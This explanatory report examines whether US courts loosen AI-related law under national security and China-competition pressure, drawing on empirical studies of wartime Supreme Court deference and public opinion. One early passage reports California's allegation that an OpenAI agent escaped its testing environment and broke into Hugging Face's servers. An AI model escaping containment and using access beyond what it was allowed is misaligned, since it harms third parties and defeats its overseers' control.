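# Whether courts bend technology law under national security and competitiveness pressure

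## What it would mean for a court to bend

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States must obey copyright law, safety statutes, export controls and other laws, and when someone accuses them of breaking these rules, a court decides. Since 2025 the federal government and some of the companies have argued that such rules will cause the country to lose its technological lead over China. They first made this argument to legislators and agencies, and now they also make it to judges. Whether judges bend legal rules in response is only partly a question about AI, because American courts heard similar arguments about other technologies during earlier wars and trade rivalries.

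### The rules and the courts

Copyright law, export controls and procurement rules are among the laws that most constrain AI developers. Under copyright law, authors and publishers can sue a developer that copied their works to train a model; developers usually reply that the copying was fair use, which US law permits. Export controls let the federal government forbid the sale abroad of certain chips, software and technical knowledge. Procurement rules set the terms on which a company may sell to government agencies, and let an agency exclude a supplier it considers dangerous.

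Liability law holds companies responsible for harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on it in November 2026 when he sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment in July and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes in its practices and take the profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

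State safety statutes are the newest constraint. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 lets developers design their own risk practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind them, which state bodies can then check. New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Large developers in New York must register by January 1, 2027, when the state's law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

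A federal case begins in a district court, where one judge usually hears the evidence and applies the law. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, where a panel of three judges reviews the ruling. The full appeals court can then rehear the case en banc and replace the panel's decision. The final appeal is to the Supreme Court, whose nine justices choose most of their cases and reject nearly all requests. Appeals judges decide legal questions afresh but accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless these are clearly wrong, so a doubtful fact the district court accepts tends to stay in the case. A district judge's ruling mainly affects the parties, while an appeals court sets precedent for every federal trial court in its region, and the Supreme Court sets it for the whole country. California's suit against OpenAI began in a state court. Cases there go through the state's appeals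 courts and can reach the US Supreme Court only on a question of federal law.

### Bending and its lookalikes

A court bends when security or competitiveness pressure leads it to decide a legal question differently from how it would have without that pressure. Researchers can't observe how the court would have ruled without the pressure, but they can compare wartime rulings with peacetime ones, or a ruling on a strategic technology with the same court's rulings on ordinary ones. A government win isn't enough to show that a court bent, because the government may have had the better case.

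A court can appear to bend when it is only following a statute that requires deference, which means accepting another body's judgment in place of its own. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

A change in the law can also look like bending. Congress can override state AI laws, and members have drafted bills to do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House version in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress passed either draft, a judge who then refused to enforce a state's AI law would be applying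 the new statute.

An executive order cannot displace state law on its own, although a federal statute can, as the law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must instead identify a state law and refer it to the Justice Department, which must then sue and win an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Until Congress acts, an administration that wants to override state rules therefore needs judges to agree.

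Rulings are hardest to classify when the legal test includes the public interest. A judge who weighs a proven military danger the same way as a proven danger to health is applying the test as it stands, but a judge who requires less proof because the rival is China has begun to bend it.

### Six points at which a ruling can give way

In a hypothetical case, a state requires developers to test whether their AI models can break into computer networks unaided, publish the results, and hold back any model that can. A developer releases such a model anyway and asks a federal district judge to strike down the law. The state asks the same judge to order the model off the market. The developer argues that this order would give a Chinese rival the lead.

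The judge must first settle the facts. The developer produces a sworn statement in which a federal official predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the company within six months if the model goes offline. Ordinarily the judge would ask how the official arrived at six months and let the state's lawyers challenge the figure. A judge who just accepts it shows fact deference, which is deference to the government's account of the facts.

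Next the judge interprets the statute. The developer has sold the model only to businesses and argues that this was not a "release". If the word plainly covers sales to businesses, a judge who chooses the narrower meaning to keep the model on sale has bent the law, even though the statute remains in force.

The developer also claims that the duty to publish test results violates its freedom of speech. The outcome depends largely on which constitutional test the judge applies. Courts apply a lenient test to many factual disclosures by businesses. Under the strictest test, the state must prove that its law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling need, and few laws pass. Race pressure would favor the strict test in this case because the developer is trying to strike down a state rule. It would favor the lenient test if the case were about the federal government's own restrictions on speech.

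A judge can also decline to decide a case. Courts dismiss suits for lack of standing when the people suing have suffered no injury of their own, and they leave some questions to the elected branches. The judge in the invented case might dismiss the state's request on the ground that the pace of AI development is a matter of foreign policy for the President and Congress.

If the state instead wins every legal point, it still needs a remedy. Before granting a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending, a federal judge considers whether the side requesting it will probably win, whether that side faces harm that money cannot repair, which side would suffer more, and whether the injunction would serve the public interest. Judges weigh similar factors before granting a permanent injunction. The judge could find that the developer broke the law but impose only a fine and leave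 the model on sale because the country needs to stay ahead.

Or the judge could pause the case for a year to see whether Congress acts. The pause would formally decide nothing, but the developer might replace the model twice before it ended.

Bending is hardest to detect when a court dismisses a case, withholds a remedy or delays a ruling, because the rule stays formally intact and a simple count of which laws survived in court would miss it. A judge who accepts a weak fact, strains the meaning of a word or picks an odd test has to defend that choice in a written opinion, where critics can find it.

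All of these moves also have innocent uses. In July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to images. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). AI Challenge Watch's running record of the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, shows that the state asked the judge to dismiss the suit for lack of standing and that the judge put the request on hold. On September 4 the judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue, but also because it had shown no irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance favored the state.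 xAI appealed the same day.

One district judge left the state rule in force even though the federal government had filed in support of the developer, xAI. The case is weak evidence on whether courts bend, because the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the law, and a ban on fake nude images has very little to do with military power.

### Two arguments and three kinds of speaker

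In the invented case, the developer blurred two claims. A security argument is that a ruling would expose the nation to military, intelligence or similar danger. A competitiveness argument is that the ruling would make the nation lose economic or technological ground to a rival, with no specific danger shown. One way to separate them is to ask what harm would follow and who would cause it. "Chinese intelligence will use this disclosure to break into power stations" is a security argument. "Fifty different state laws will slow our companies down" is a competitiveness argument, even if the speaker adds the words "national security".

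Speakers often combine arguments about national security and competitiveness. In the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum to all staff, the Attorney General created a unit whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The memorandum quotes the President on "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". Its objection to state laws is the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, and it identifies no danger that any particular state law would create.

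It also matters who raises the national security or competitiveness concern. When the government is a party, it can submit evidence from officials who know things that a judge does not, and the other side can contest that evidence. Judges do not always accept the government's claims. In one of Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon, a judge found that the government had acted in retaliation rather than in response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

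With less effort, the government can also give its view in a lawsuit to which it is not a party, by having the Justice Department file a statement of interest. The department's August filing for xAI was one (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The department has also filed its views on copyright in AI training. A judge may find such a statement persuasive but has no duty to follow it.

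A private company has the weakest claim to deference, because it has money at stake and no public responsibility for defense. But it can invoke the government's authority. When xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems, its complaint cited White House executive orders and federal warnings that a patchwork of state laws could undermine US leadership in AI and national security, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026).

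The Justice Department then joined the Colorado suit as a party. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the department's own complaint alleged that the state law compels discrimination by race and sex, a constitutional claim that does not depend on competition with China. Competition with China is not itself a legal ground for a lawsuit, so that argument has to work through some ordinary doctrine, at one of the six points. In Colorado, the developer, xAI, got relief without any ruling. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction, which xAI would file only after the state had finished writing its detailed rules. The parties arranged this delay themselves, so it is weak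 evidence of whether the judge would bend.

### The erosion argument

Many people expect the race with China to loosen the rules on AI developers. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how this happens among lawmakers and agencies. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a state should postpone or thin out its safety rules until its developers hold a secure lead, and tidy up afterwards. The erosion argument extends the worry to judges. It has four premises:

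1. Judges come to see the AI race as a security emergency.
2. In emergencies judges give the government more room.
3. That room reaches the rules that bind AI developers.
4. The government uses the room to loosen those rules, not to tighten them.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. The figures are only an illustration, but they show why a good case for the second premise, which has the longest history behind it, is not enough to establish the conclusion.

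The third premise is not obvious. In the classic emergency case, the government defends its own action, such as a detention or a seizure. Many rules on AI developers instead reach court in disputes between a company and a state or copyright owner, where the judge has no federal decision to defer to. The fourth premise is a claim about politics, and it can fail because a government given more freedom by the courts could press harder on AI companies. The Senate draft would give the federal government a power to block models that it now lacks, and the Pentagon used its procurement powers against an American developer.

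The argument can also miss erosion that takes another route. A judge might accept a plain competitiveness argument without seeing any emergency at all.

### Is there a race?

The first premise depends on what judges believe, and they live in a country whose politicians constantly talk about the AI race. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, 2026). *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects many more examples. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match people's. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned that a country behind China on AI would be behind in everything. In September 2026, House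 Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge, according to Reuters reporting cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

AI companies also make this argument, usually when asking the government for something. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, which warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and sought relief from 781 proposed state bills. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. The tactic predates the current administration. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* describes how a group with funding from Meta ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

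Law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the idea that AI competition is a race, because it has no finish line. They also argue that leads don't last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later, partly because o1 had shown that the method worked. If leaders help followers catch up in this way, speeding up American development also speeds up China's. Abiri makes the same point with figures from 2025, when the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules often help innovation and that unregulated AI is itself a security threat.

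Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. The best reason to expect a lasting lead in AI is that a system able to improve itself might keep pulling further ahead. They doubt this would happen because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. Much of their case depends on this forecast.

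Another critic, Bauschard (2026), accepts part of the race argument. *The Race to What?* agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he demonstrates. Amodei himself has called on AI companies to slow down for safety. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, question how real the race is. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed reject the zero-sum framing altogether, though they were speaking to a state-linked newspaper with its own interest in the matter.

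The first premise holds if judges believe in the emergency, or accept that the President does, even if they resolve none of this. But the people quoted on the race are politicians, executives and scholars, not judges, and the argument has often failed even among politicians. In 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, though supporters warned of defeat by China. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months after Trump warned the states against regulating AI, they were increasingly doing so.

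## What studies of decided cases show about the Supreme Court in wartime

The erosion argument assumes that judges defer more to the government in an emergency. Most American legal scholars have long believed this, usually because of a few famous rulings such as *Korematsu* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005), in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, objected that a few famous rulings can support almost any view of the Court. Scholars tend to pick cases that fit their view, whether they expect deference and cite rulings in which the justices deferred or see the Court as a guardian of rights and cite the defeats of wartime presidents. Few of them account for the politics of the sitting justices, and some never compare wartime rulings with peacetime ones.

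Epstein and colleagues examined all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the Court heard and decided with a signed opinion from its 1941 term through its 2001 term (a term begins in October and runs into the next summer). The cases concern criminal procedure, discrimination, free speech and religion, due process, privacy and the rights of lawyers. For each case, they recorded whether the Court ruled for or against the person who claimed a right.

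### Matching wartime cases to peacetime ones

Epstein and colleagues counted five wars: World War II, Korea, Vietnam, the 1991 Gulf War and the first months of the war in Afghanistan. They did not count the Cold War. They classified a case as wartime if the justices heard oral argument during one of the five wars. They used the argument date because the justices take their first vote within days of the argument and seldom change the winner afterwards. About 23% of the cases were wartime cases.

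The researchers also found only 134 cases that a war had directly caused. In each, the dispute began during a war and arose from it, as when a man refused the draft or the military seized property. They judged this from the facts of the case, not from what the Court wrote about the war, because justices who have already decided to rule for the government may be more likely to mention it.

For any case *i*, let Y<sub>i</sub>(1) be the result if the Court hears it in wartime and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) the result if the Court hears the same case in peacetime, with 1 for a pro-rights ruling and 0 for the opposite. The effect of war on that case is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0). If war makes the Court reject rights claims it would uphold in peacetime, the difference is −1 in at least some cases. Only one of the two results ever happens, so researchers estimate the average difference by comparing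 wartime cases with peacetime cases that closely resemble them.

Close resemblance matters here because liberal justices controlled the Court during most of the war years. These invented figures show how that could mislead:

| Court | Wartime cases | Pro-rights rulings | Peacetime cases | Pro-rights rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Conservative | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
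| All | 100 | 54 (54%) | 100 | 46 (46%) |

Under either kind of Court, people claiming a right won ten percentage points less often in wartime. The totals in the bottom row show them winning more often in wartime because a liberal Court heard most of the wartime cases.

Matching corrects for this by pairing each wartime case with a peacetime case from a similar Court and dropping cases without a match. In the table, that leaves 20 pairs from liberal Courts and 20 from conservative ones. If the remaining wartime cases are typical, rights claimants win 18 of 40 cases in wartime and 22 of 40 in peacetime, and the ten-point drop reappears.

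Epstein and colleagues matched cases on the politics of the middle justice, the direction of the lower court's ruling, the term, whether the term came before 1975, and whether the decision made the front page of the *New York Times*. They took each justice's politics from newspaper editorials written before the Senate confirmed that justice, so that wartime votes could not affect the measure. Because few cases agree on every trait, they also calculated a propensity score for each case, which is the estimated probability that a case with those traits came up in wartime, and paired the cases with the closest scores.

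### Ordinary cases and war cases

The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how much a war changes the probability of a pro-rights ruling. The standard error in parentheses indicates how far chance alone could easily have moved each estimate.

| Method | Ordinary cases | War-related cases |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all cases | −7 (3) | +9 (9) |
| Exact match on everything except the term | −7 (3) | +8 (11) |
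| Exact match on everything | −16 (7) | no estimate |
| Closest propensity score | −11 (4) | −2 (13) |
| Closest propensity score, with further adjustment | −10 (3) | −1 (12) |

In ordinary cases, every method showed that the Court ruled for rights claimants less often in wartime, and Epstein and colleagues estimated the drop at about ten percentage points. Claimants have won roughly half of these cases since 1953, so with a drop of that size they would win about a fifth fewer cases. The drop was largest in First Amendment cases (13 points), followed by civil rights (10) and criminal procedure (8). The researchers found no effect in due process cases, which include disputes over government takings of property.

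The researchers found no effect in the cases that a war had caused, where nearly everyone who had written on the subject expected it to be strongest.

This surprising result is weaker than it sounds because the estimate of −1 has a standard error of 12. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of more than 20 points to a rise of more than 20, including a ten-point drop, the same as in ordinary cases. Epstein and colleagues wrote that their analysis would have found any large effects, but 134 cases are too few to show that the justices treat war cases differently from other cases.

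The comparison group is also odd. A war-related dispute had to begin during a war, so the peacetime cases in this group mostly came from a war that had ended. The researchers were in effect comparing draft cases heard during the fighting with draft cases heard afterwards. If the justices deferred to the military equally in both, the measured effect would be zero despite that deference.

Epstein and colleagues accepted the result as real and proposed an explanation. In ordinary cases, they suggested, the justices weigh a person's rights against the needs of society, and during a war they give security more weight. In 2003, for example, the Court upheld a law school's affirmative action program partly because retired officers had told it that the armed forces needed a diverse officer corps. In war cases, the justices avoid that weighing and focus on whether the branches of government followed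 the proper procedure, asking whether Congress authorized what the President did. The answer can favor either side, so a war need not push the average result in one direction.

Epstein and colleagues had some support for this theory. The most liberal Courts were about 15 percentage points more likely than the others to rule for rights claimants in ordinary cases, but only 6 points more likely in war cases, a gap that chance could easily explain. A justice's politics is usually the best predictor of a vote, so if it seems not to predict votes in war cases, the justices might have been deciding a different kind of question. But the 6-point estimate has a standard error of 12 points, so politics could easily matter as much in war cases as in the rest. Epstein and colleagues acknowledged that they built the theory from the same data, so its fit with those data is not an independent test.

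### When the government is a party

Howell and Ahmed (2012), in *Voting For The President*, asked whether the federal government itself wins more often in wartime. They collected 2,193 Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the United States, a cabinet member or the President was a party. They used the same list of wars but extended the period after September 11, 2001, to the end of 2007. They mainly compared how the same justice voted in wartime and in peacetime, usually under the same president, rather than relying on matching. This comparison removes the problem that different justices sat in different periods.

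Across all these cases war made no difference. The government won 63% of its wartime cases and 65% of its peacetime ones.

Howell and Ahmed then looked for the cases that presidents cared about most. They focused on the slightly under 13% of cases that the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, argued in person. In those cases, justices were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to vote for the government during major wars. The result falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If war had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% to 15% of the time.

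The gap was much larger when they looked only at cases about the meaning of a statute. In those that the Solicitor General argued, war raised the government's chance of winning a justice's vote by about 15 points, a statistically significant estimate. They found no effect in constitutional cases and offer two possible explanations. The justices may disregard war when they interpret the Constitution. Or justices who want to rule against a wartime president may choose to decide the case on constitutional grounds, which would concentrate the government's losses in that category and hide any deference.

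The 15-point estimate held up under several statistical methods, although matching reduced it to 11 or 12 points, and it was not due to World War II alone. But it rests on few cases, since the Solicitor General argued only 99 of the wartime cases and some of those were constitutional. Researchers who keep dividing their data will eventually find an effect by chance, but here there was at least a prior reason to divide the cases by type of law. The legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes had argued that wartime judges look to Congress for guidance and cover. If they do, deference should appear where Congress has passed a statute.

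The two studies measured different outcomes, so their findings can both be true, even though one found an effect mainly outside war cases and the other found it in the cases closest to the president. Epstein and colleagues counted how often a person claiming a right won, and in many of those cases the opponent was a state or city. Howell and Ahmed counted how often the federal government won, including in tax and business disputes where nobody claimed a civil liberty. The Court could become harsher toward defendants in state criminal cases without changing how it treats the federal government.

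The studies mostly agree where they overlap. Epstein and colleagues also checked whether the United States did better in wartime, as a party or as an outside adviser to the Court, and found that it did not. Howell and Ahmed found the same across all government cases. In constitutional cases that someone other than the Solicitor General argued, their estimates of the wartime shift toward the government ranged from 6 to 10 points. Those estimates are too imprecise to prove anything, but they are close to the ten-point drop in ordinary rights cases.

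Nancy Staudt's 2011 study of tax cases found a smaller effect. As Howell and Ahmed summarize it, the Supreme Court was about 4 percentage points more likely to side with the government during wars that required Congress to take some step to prepare the country. Using other measures of wartime, she did not find that the Court favored rulings that brought in more revenue.

### How long the effect lasts

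Epstein and colleagues found that the Court's support for rights recovered after wars ended, which suggests that wartime rulings do not permanently lower the protection of rights. If they did, even a short emergency could do lasting damage. The study saw no sign that the wartime drop in support grew or shrank over successive wars, though it was consistent in World War II and small in Vietnam.

Howell and Ahmed looked at the months around the beginning and end of each war. Justices were 26 to 36 percentage points more likely to vote for the government in the three to five months after a war began than in the same period before it. Support for the government in statutory cases appeared to fall after a war ended, though most of those estimates could be due to chance. The estimated increase at the start of wars seems too large, since it comes from only five outbreaks of war and the same researchers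 found no effect in government cases over whole wars. If the increase is real, most of it must fade as the war continues.

*Judging Civil Liberties During Crisis*, Levey's 2013 dissertation, covers the Supreme Court's 1994 to 2004 terms, when the same nine justices served. The Court became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after the September 11 attacks, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms. Epstein and colleagues had expected a sharp turn to the right for as long as the war on terror remained as severe as earlier wars. The effect disappeared while American troops were still fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq.

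Even the first of those two terms is in dispute, because Levey notes that Epstein and colleagues found more support for rights claimants in the 2001 term, when their data ended. One crisis and one group of justices are too little evidence to show how long such effects usually last. But if they are short, that would matter a great deal for a rivalry that has no clear start and could last for decades.

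The justices' opinions suggest that they respond to how urgent a war seems. In *Wartime Judgments of Presidential Power*, Howell (2009) read the opinions in three of the best-known cases that presidents lost over wartime measures, from 1866, 1952 and 2008. He chose them because they were the least likely to show deference, reasoning that if the justices accepted the case for deference even there, they surely accept it elsewhere. In each case nearly every justice, including those who ruled against the president, allowed that a more pressing danger or a more necessary policy could have changed the result. The first ruling came after the Civil War had ended, and the other two came late in unpopular wars.

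This is good evidence that judges consider deference legitimate, but we can infer little from it about how often they defer. Even a justice who is about to rule against a wartime president has good reason to acknowledge the danger first. Howell accepts this point and adds that justices may choose a result for political reasons and then look for arguments to support it.

### Lower courts and other countries

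Nearly all of this research concerns the Supreme Court, but most lawsuits end in lower courts. In 2006, Tom Clark examined federal appeals court rulings in noncriminal cases in which the United States was a party. According to Howell and Ahmed, he found that appeals judges showed the government no extra deference in wartime, and his results suggested that they were significantly more likely to rule against it. Clark called for much more analysis before anyone drew a broad conclusion.

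War may affect the Supreme Court more than the appeals courts. Epstein and colleagues pointed out that the Supreme Court is far more visible and may therefore have more to fear from a clash with a wartime president. But an appeals judge who reads a Supreme Court opinion that defers to the government may feel bound to follow it, which would spread the effect to the appeals courts even if their judges felt no pressure of their own.

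Evidence from abroad suggests that the pattern is not limited to the United States. Levey built a new dataset of criminal appeals decided by India's Supreme Court between 2000 and 2011 and found that the court was less favorable to defendants during the three international crises in that period. He also cites earlier work by C. Neal Tate and Stacia Haynie, who found that the supreme courts of India and the Philippines largely deferred to the government during declared states of emergency. But a declared emergency often gives a government new legal powers, and a court that upholds those powers may only be applying the law in force at the time.

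### Which disputes reach a court

All these studies cover only disputes that people brought to court and didn't settle, and matching can't fully correct for that. The Priest-Klein model, economists' standard account of which cases settle, predicts that people settle cases whose outcome they can foresee and litigate the close ones, so each side wins about half the time.

The way cases are selected for litigation can hide a court's shift toward the government in wartime. Suppose a judge scores the strength of the government's evidence from 0 to 100 and rules for the government above 50 in peacetime but above 30 in wartime. If both sides know these thresholds, they will litigate the cases that score around 50 in peacetime and around 30 in wartime, and settle or drop the rest. The government will win about half of its cases in both periods. A researcher who counts wins will find no effect, even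 though the judge accepts much weaker evidence in wartime.

A government at war may also take more extreme measures, so that even deferential judges rule against it more often and look less deferential than they are. Or it may bring only its strongest cases to the Supreme Court and abandon the weak ones, which would make the justices look more deferential even if they had changed nothing.

Both groups of researchers looked for such distortions. Epstein and colleagues could compare the facts of cases in only one field of law, search and seizure. They looked at facts such as whether the police had a warrant and whether they searched a home, and found that wartime cases were about as extreme as peacetime ones. Howell and Ahmed used Clark's sample to follow cases up from the appeals courts. The losing side took 43% of wartime rulings and 46% of peacetime rulings to the Supreme Court, which agreed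 to hear 11% of the wartime appeals and 8% of the peacetime ones. None of these differences was larger than chance would explain.

Howell and Ahmed concede that the cases can still differ even when their numbers are equal. Their best check relies on the Supreme Court choosing its cases months ahead, so that when a war breaks out, the justices are still working through disputes they selected in peacetime. The government did better after a war began even in cases the justices had heard beforehand. The lawyers could not have chosen or argued those cases with the war in mind, so if the effect is not due to chance, the most likely explanation is a change in how the justices decided.

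### From wars to a technology race

None of these researchers would count the AI race as a war. The nearest historical parallel is the Cold War, a long technological and military rivalry with another great power, and Epstein and colleagues treated its quieter years as peacetime. Many of the cases they compared with the wartime ones come from those years. If rivalry with the Soviet Union made the justices more deferential throughout, that deference is part of the study's baseline and wouldn't appear in the results. The study therefore can't show whether a rivalry without fighting affects the Court's decisions.

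Two of its other measures come a little closer. One added the Berlin Blockade, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Iran hostage crisis and September 11 to the list of wars, and the results held. But the wars still supplied most of the cases, so this does not show that a crisis without a war is enough to affect the Court. The other measure counted periods when an international event raised the president's approval by at least ten points, and the researchers found little effect on the Court. A rise in the president's approval over AI may therefore not be enough to influence the justices.

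The direction of the effect is an even bigger problem for the erosion argument. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, people who claim a constitutional or civil right against the government win less often in wartime, and the drop is largest in First Amendment cases. An AI developer that argues a state's disclosure law violates its freedom of speech is making a First Amendment claim. If judges treated the AI race as they treat wars, the developer would be more likely to lose and the law more likely to survive.

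Epstein and colleagues also found that in disputes over the division of power between the federal government and the states, the federal side did worse in wartime. They had only 68 matched cases and declined to rely on the finding. Still, states that regulate AI might take some comfort from it, since it gives no support to the idea that state laws give way when the nation is under threat.

Howell and Ahmed's 15-point effect transfers more easily, at least to cases in which the federal government defends its own use of a statute, such as those over export controls or procurement rules. But the effect favors the president's position, which may be to restrict a developer.

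This evidence applies less directly to copyright suits over AI training, because the parties are usually private and neither dataset includes such disputes. The Justice Department can still file its views, but Epstein and colleagues found that war gave no advantage to the side the federal government supported when it took part only as an outside adviser.

Epstein and colleagues recorded only who won at the Supreme Court, so their data would also miss cases where a lower court yielded to pressure by withholding a remedy or delaying a ruling.

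## Whether judges follow public opinion, and what the public wants on AI

A race with China could also influence judges through public opinion. If judges tend to follow public opinion, and voters came to believe that AI rules help China, courts might loosen the rules even without deferring to the government over an emergency. If voters want AI restrained, the same tendency would protect the rules.

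### Measuring the public mood

Most research on this question uses the public mood, an index that the political scientist James Stimson built from hundreds of survey questions that pollsters have asked repeatedly. American opinion on crime, race, welfare and military spending tends to move together, so a single number can summarize how liberal or conservative the country is at a given time. Between 1958 and 2008 the index ranged from about 51 to 74, with higher numbers meaning a more liberal public.

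Researchers compare the index with the share of Supreme Court decisions that a standard database classifies as liberal. The database counts a decision as liberal if it favors a criminal defendant, an individual claiming a right against the government, or the government in a dispute over regulating business. A ruling that made an AI developer obey a safety statute would usually count as liberal. But if the developer challenged the statute as a violation of free speech, a ruling for the developer might also count as liberal, so a liberal public mood doesn't clearly predict the result of such a case.

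### Two routes from voters to justices

Voters can influence the Supreme Court by electing the presidents and senators who choose new justices. *Does Public Opinion Influence the Supreme Court?* (Epstein and Martin, 2010) reports that virtually every study finds this effect. The effect is slow because justices serve for life and a president may replace only one or two.

Sitting justices might also adjust their decisions. The Court has no army or budget of its own and relies on others to obey its rulings, so justices may avoid straying too far from public opinion in order to protect the Court's standing. Or their own views may change in response to the same events that change the public's, in which case they would appear to follow public opinion without considering it.

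If justices respond to public opinion itself, polls about AI should help predict their rulings. If they respond to events instead, their rulings depend on their own reactions to news about AI and China, and polls are only a rough guide to those reactions.

Mishler and Sheehan (1993), in *The Supreme Court as a Countermajoritarian Institution?*, found evidence that public opinion influenced the Court in two ways between 1956 and 1989. The Court's membership changed in line with earlier shifts in the presidency and Congress, and its decisions also followed public opinion slightly when the membership stayed the same. After 1981 the relationship disappeared or even reversed, which Mishler and Sheehan attributed to an unbroken run of conservative-to-moderate appointments.

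Norpoth and Segal (1994) soon challenged the second route in *Popular Influence on Supreme Court Decisions*. They reanalyzed the same data and found no direct influence. Instead, they found one abrupt and lasting shift in the Court's decisions, which is what new appointments would produce. Mishler and Sheehan stood by their result in a reply in the same exchange.

In 2008 Micheal Giles, Bethany Blackstone and Richard Vining examined the votes of individual justices who served between 1956 and 1999. According to Epstein and Martin's summary, the three found a small effect of public opinion that might apply to as few as 20% of the justices. They thought the most likely cause was a change in the justices' own views rather than a wish to protect the Court.

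### Separating opinion from events

Casillas, Enns and Wohlfarth tried to separate the two explanations in *How Public Opinion Constrains the U.S. Supreme Court* (2011). They studied the 45 terms from 1956 to 2000 and counted only decisions that reversed a lower court, because earlier research suggested that these best reveal the Court's leanings.

They began with six conditions that move the public mood: unemployment, inflation, inequality, the homicide rate, military spending and the direction of major new laws. They used these to predict how far the middle justice's ideology would have shifted as those conditions changed. The public mood still predicted the Court's decisions after they accounted for that shift and for the justices' views on joining the Court.

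Let L<sub>t</sub> be the percentage of liberal reversals in term *t* and M<sub>t</sub> the public mood. Leaving out the terms for ideology, they estimated:

L<sub>t</sub> − L<sub>t−1</sub> = 1.59(M<sub>t</sub> − M<sub>t−1</sub>) + 0.87M<sub>t−1</sub> − 0.83L<sub>t−1</sub>

If the mood rises by one point and stays there, the liberal share rises by 1.59 points at once. It then settles about 1.05 points above its starting level, where the last two terms balance (0.87 ÷ 0.83).

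A typical swing in the public mood is about four points, which would change the liberal share of reversals by a little over four percentage points, or about two cases in a term with fifty reversals. A typical change in the justices' ideology had an effect almost three times as large. The estimated effect of the mood, 1.05 percentage points per point, has a standard error of 0.51, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

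The method also removes only the shared influences that the six conditions capture. A frightening news story about Chinese AI could change the minds of both voters and justices without affecting unemployment or the homicide rate. It would then look in this analysis as if the justices had followed the public.

Casillas and colleagues also divided the cases by whether the ruling made the front page of the *New York Times* the next day. Public opinion had a statistically significant effect in the other cases, where a one-point change in mood eventually moved the liberal share by 1.14 points. In front-page cases the estimate was 0.56 points, which chance could easily explain. Casillas and colleagues suggest that justices follow the public in minor cases to build goodwill, then use it up in the major cases they care most about.

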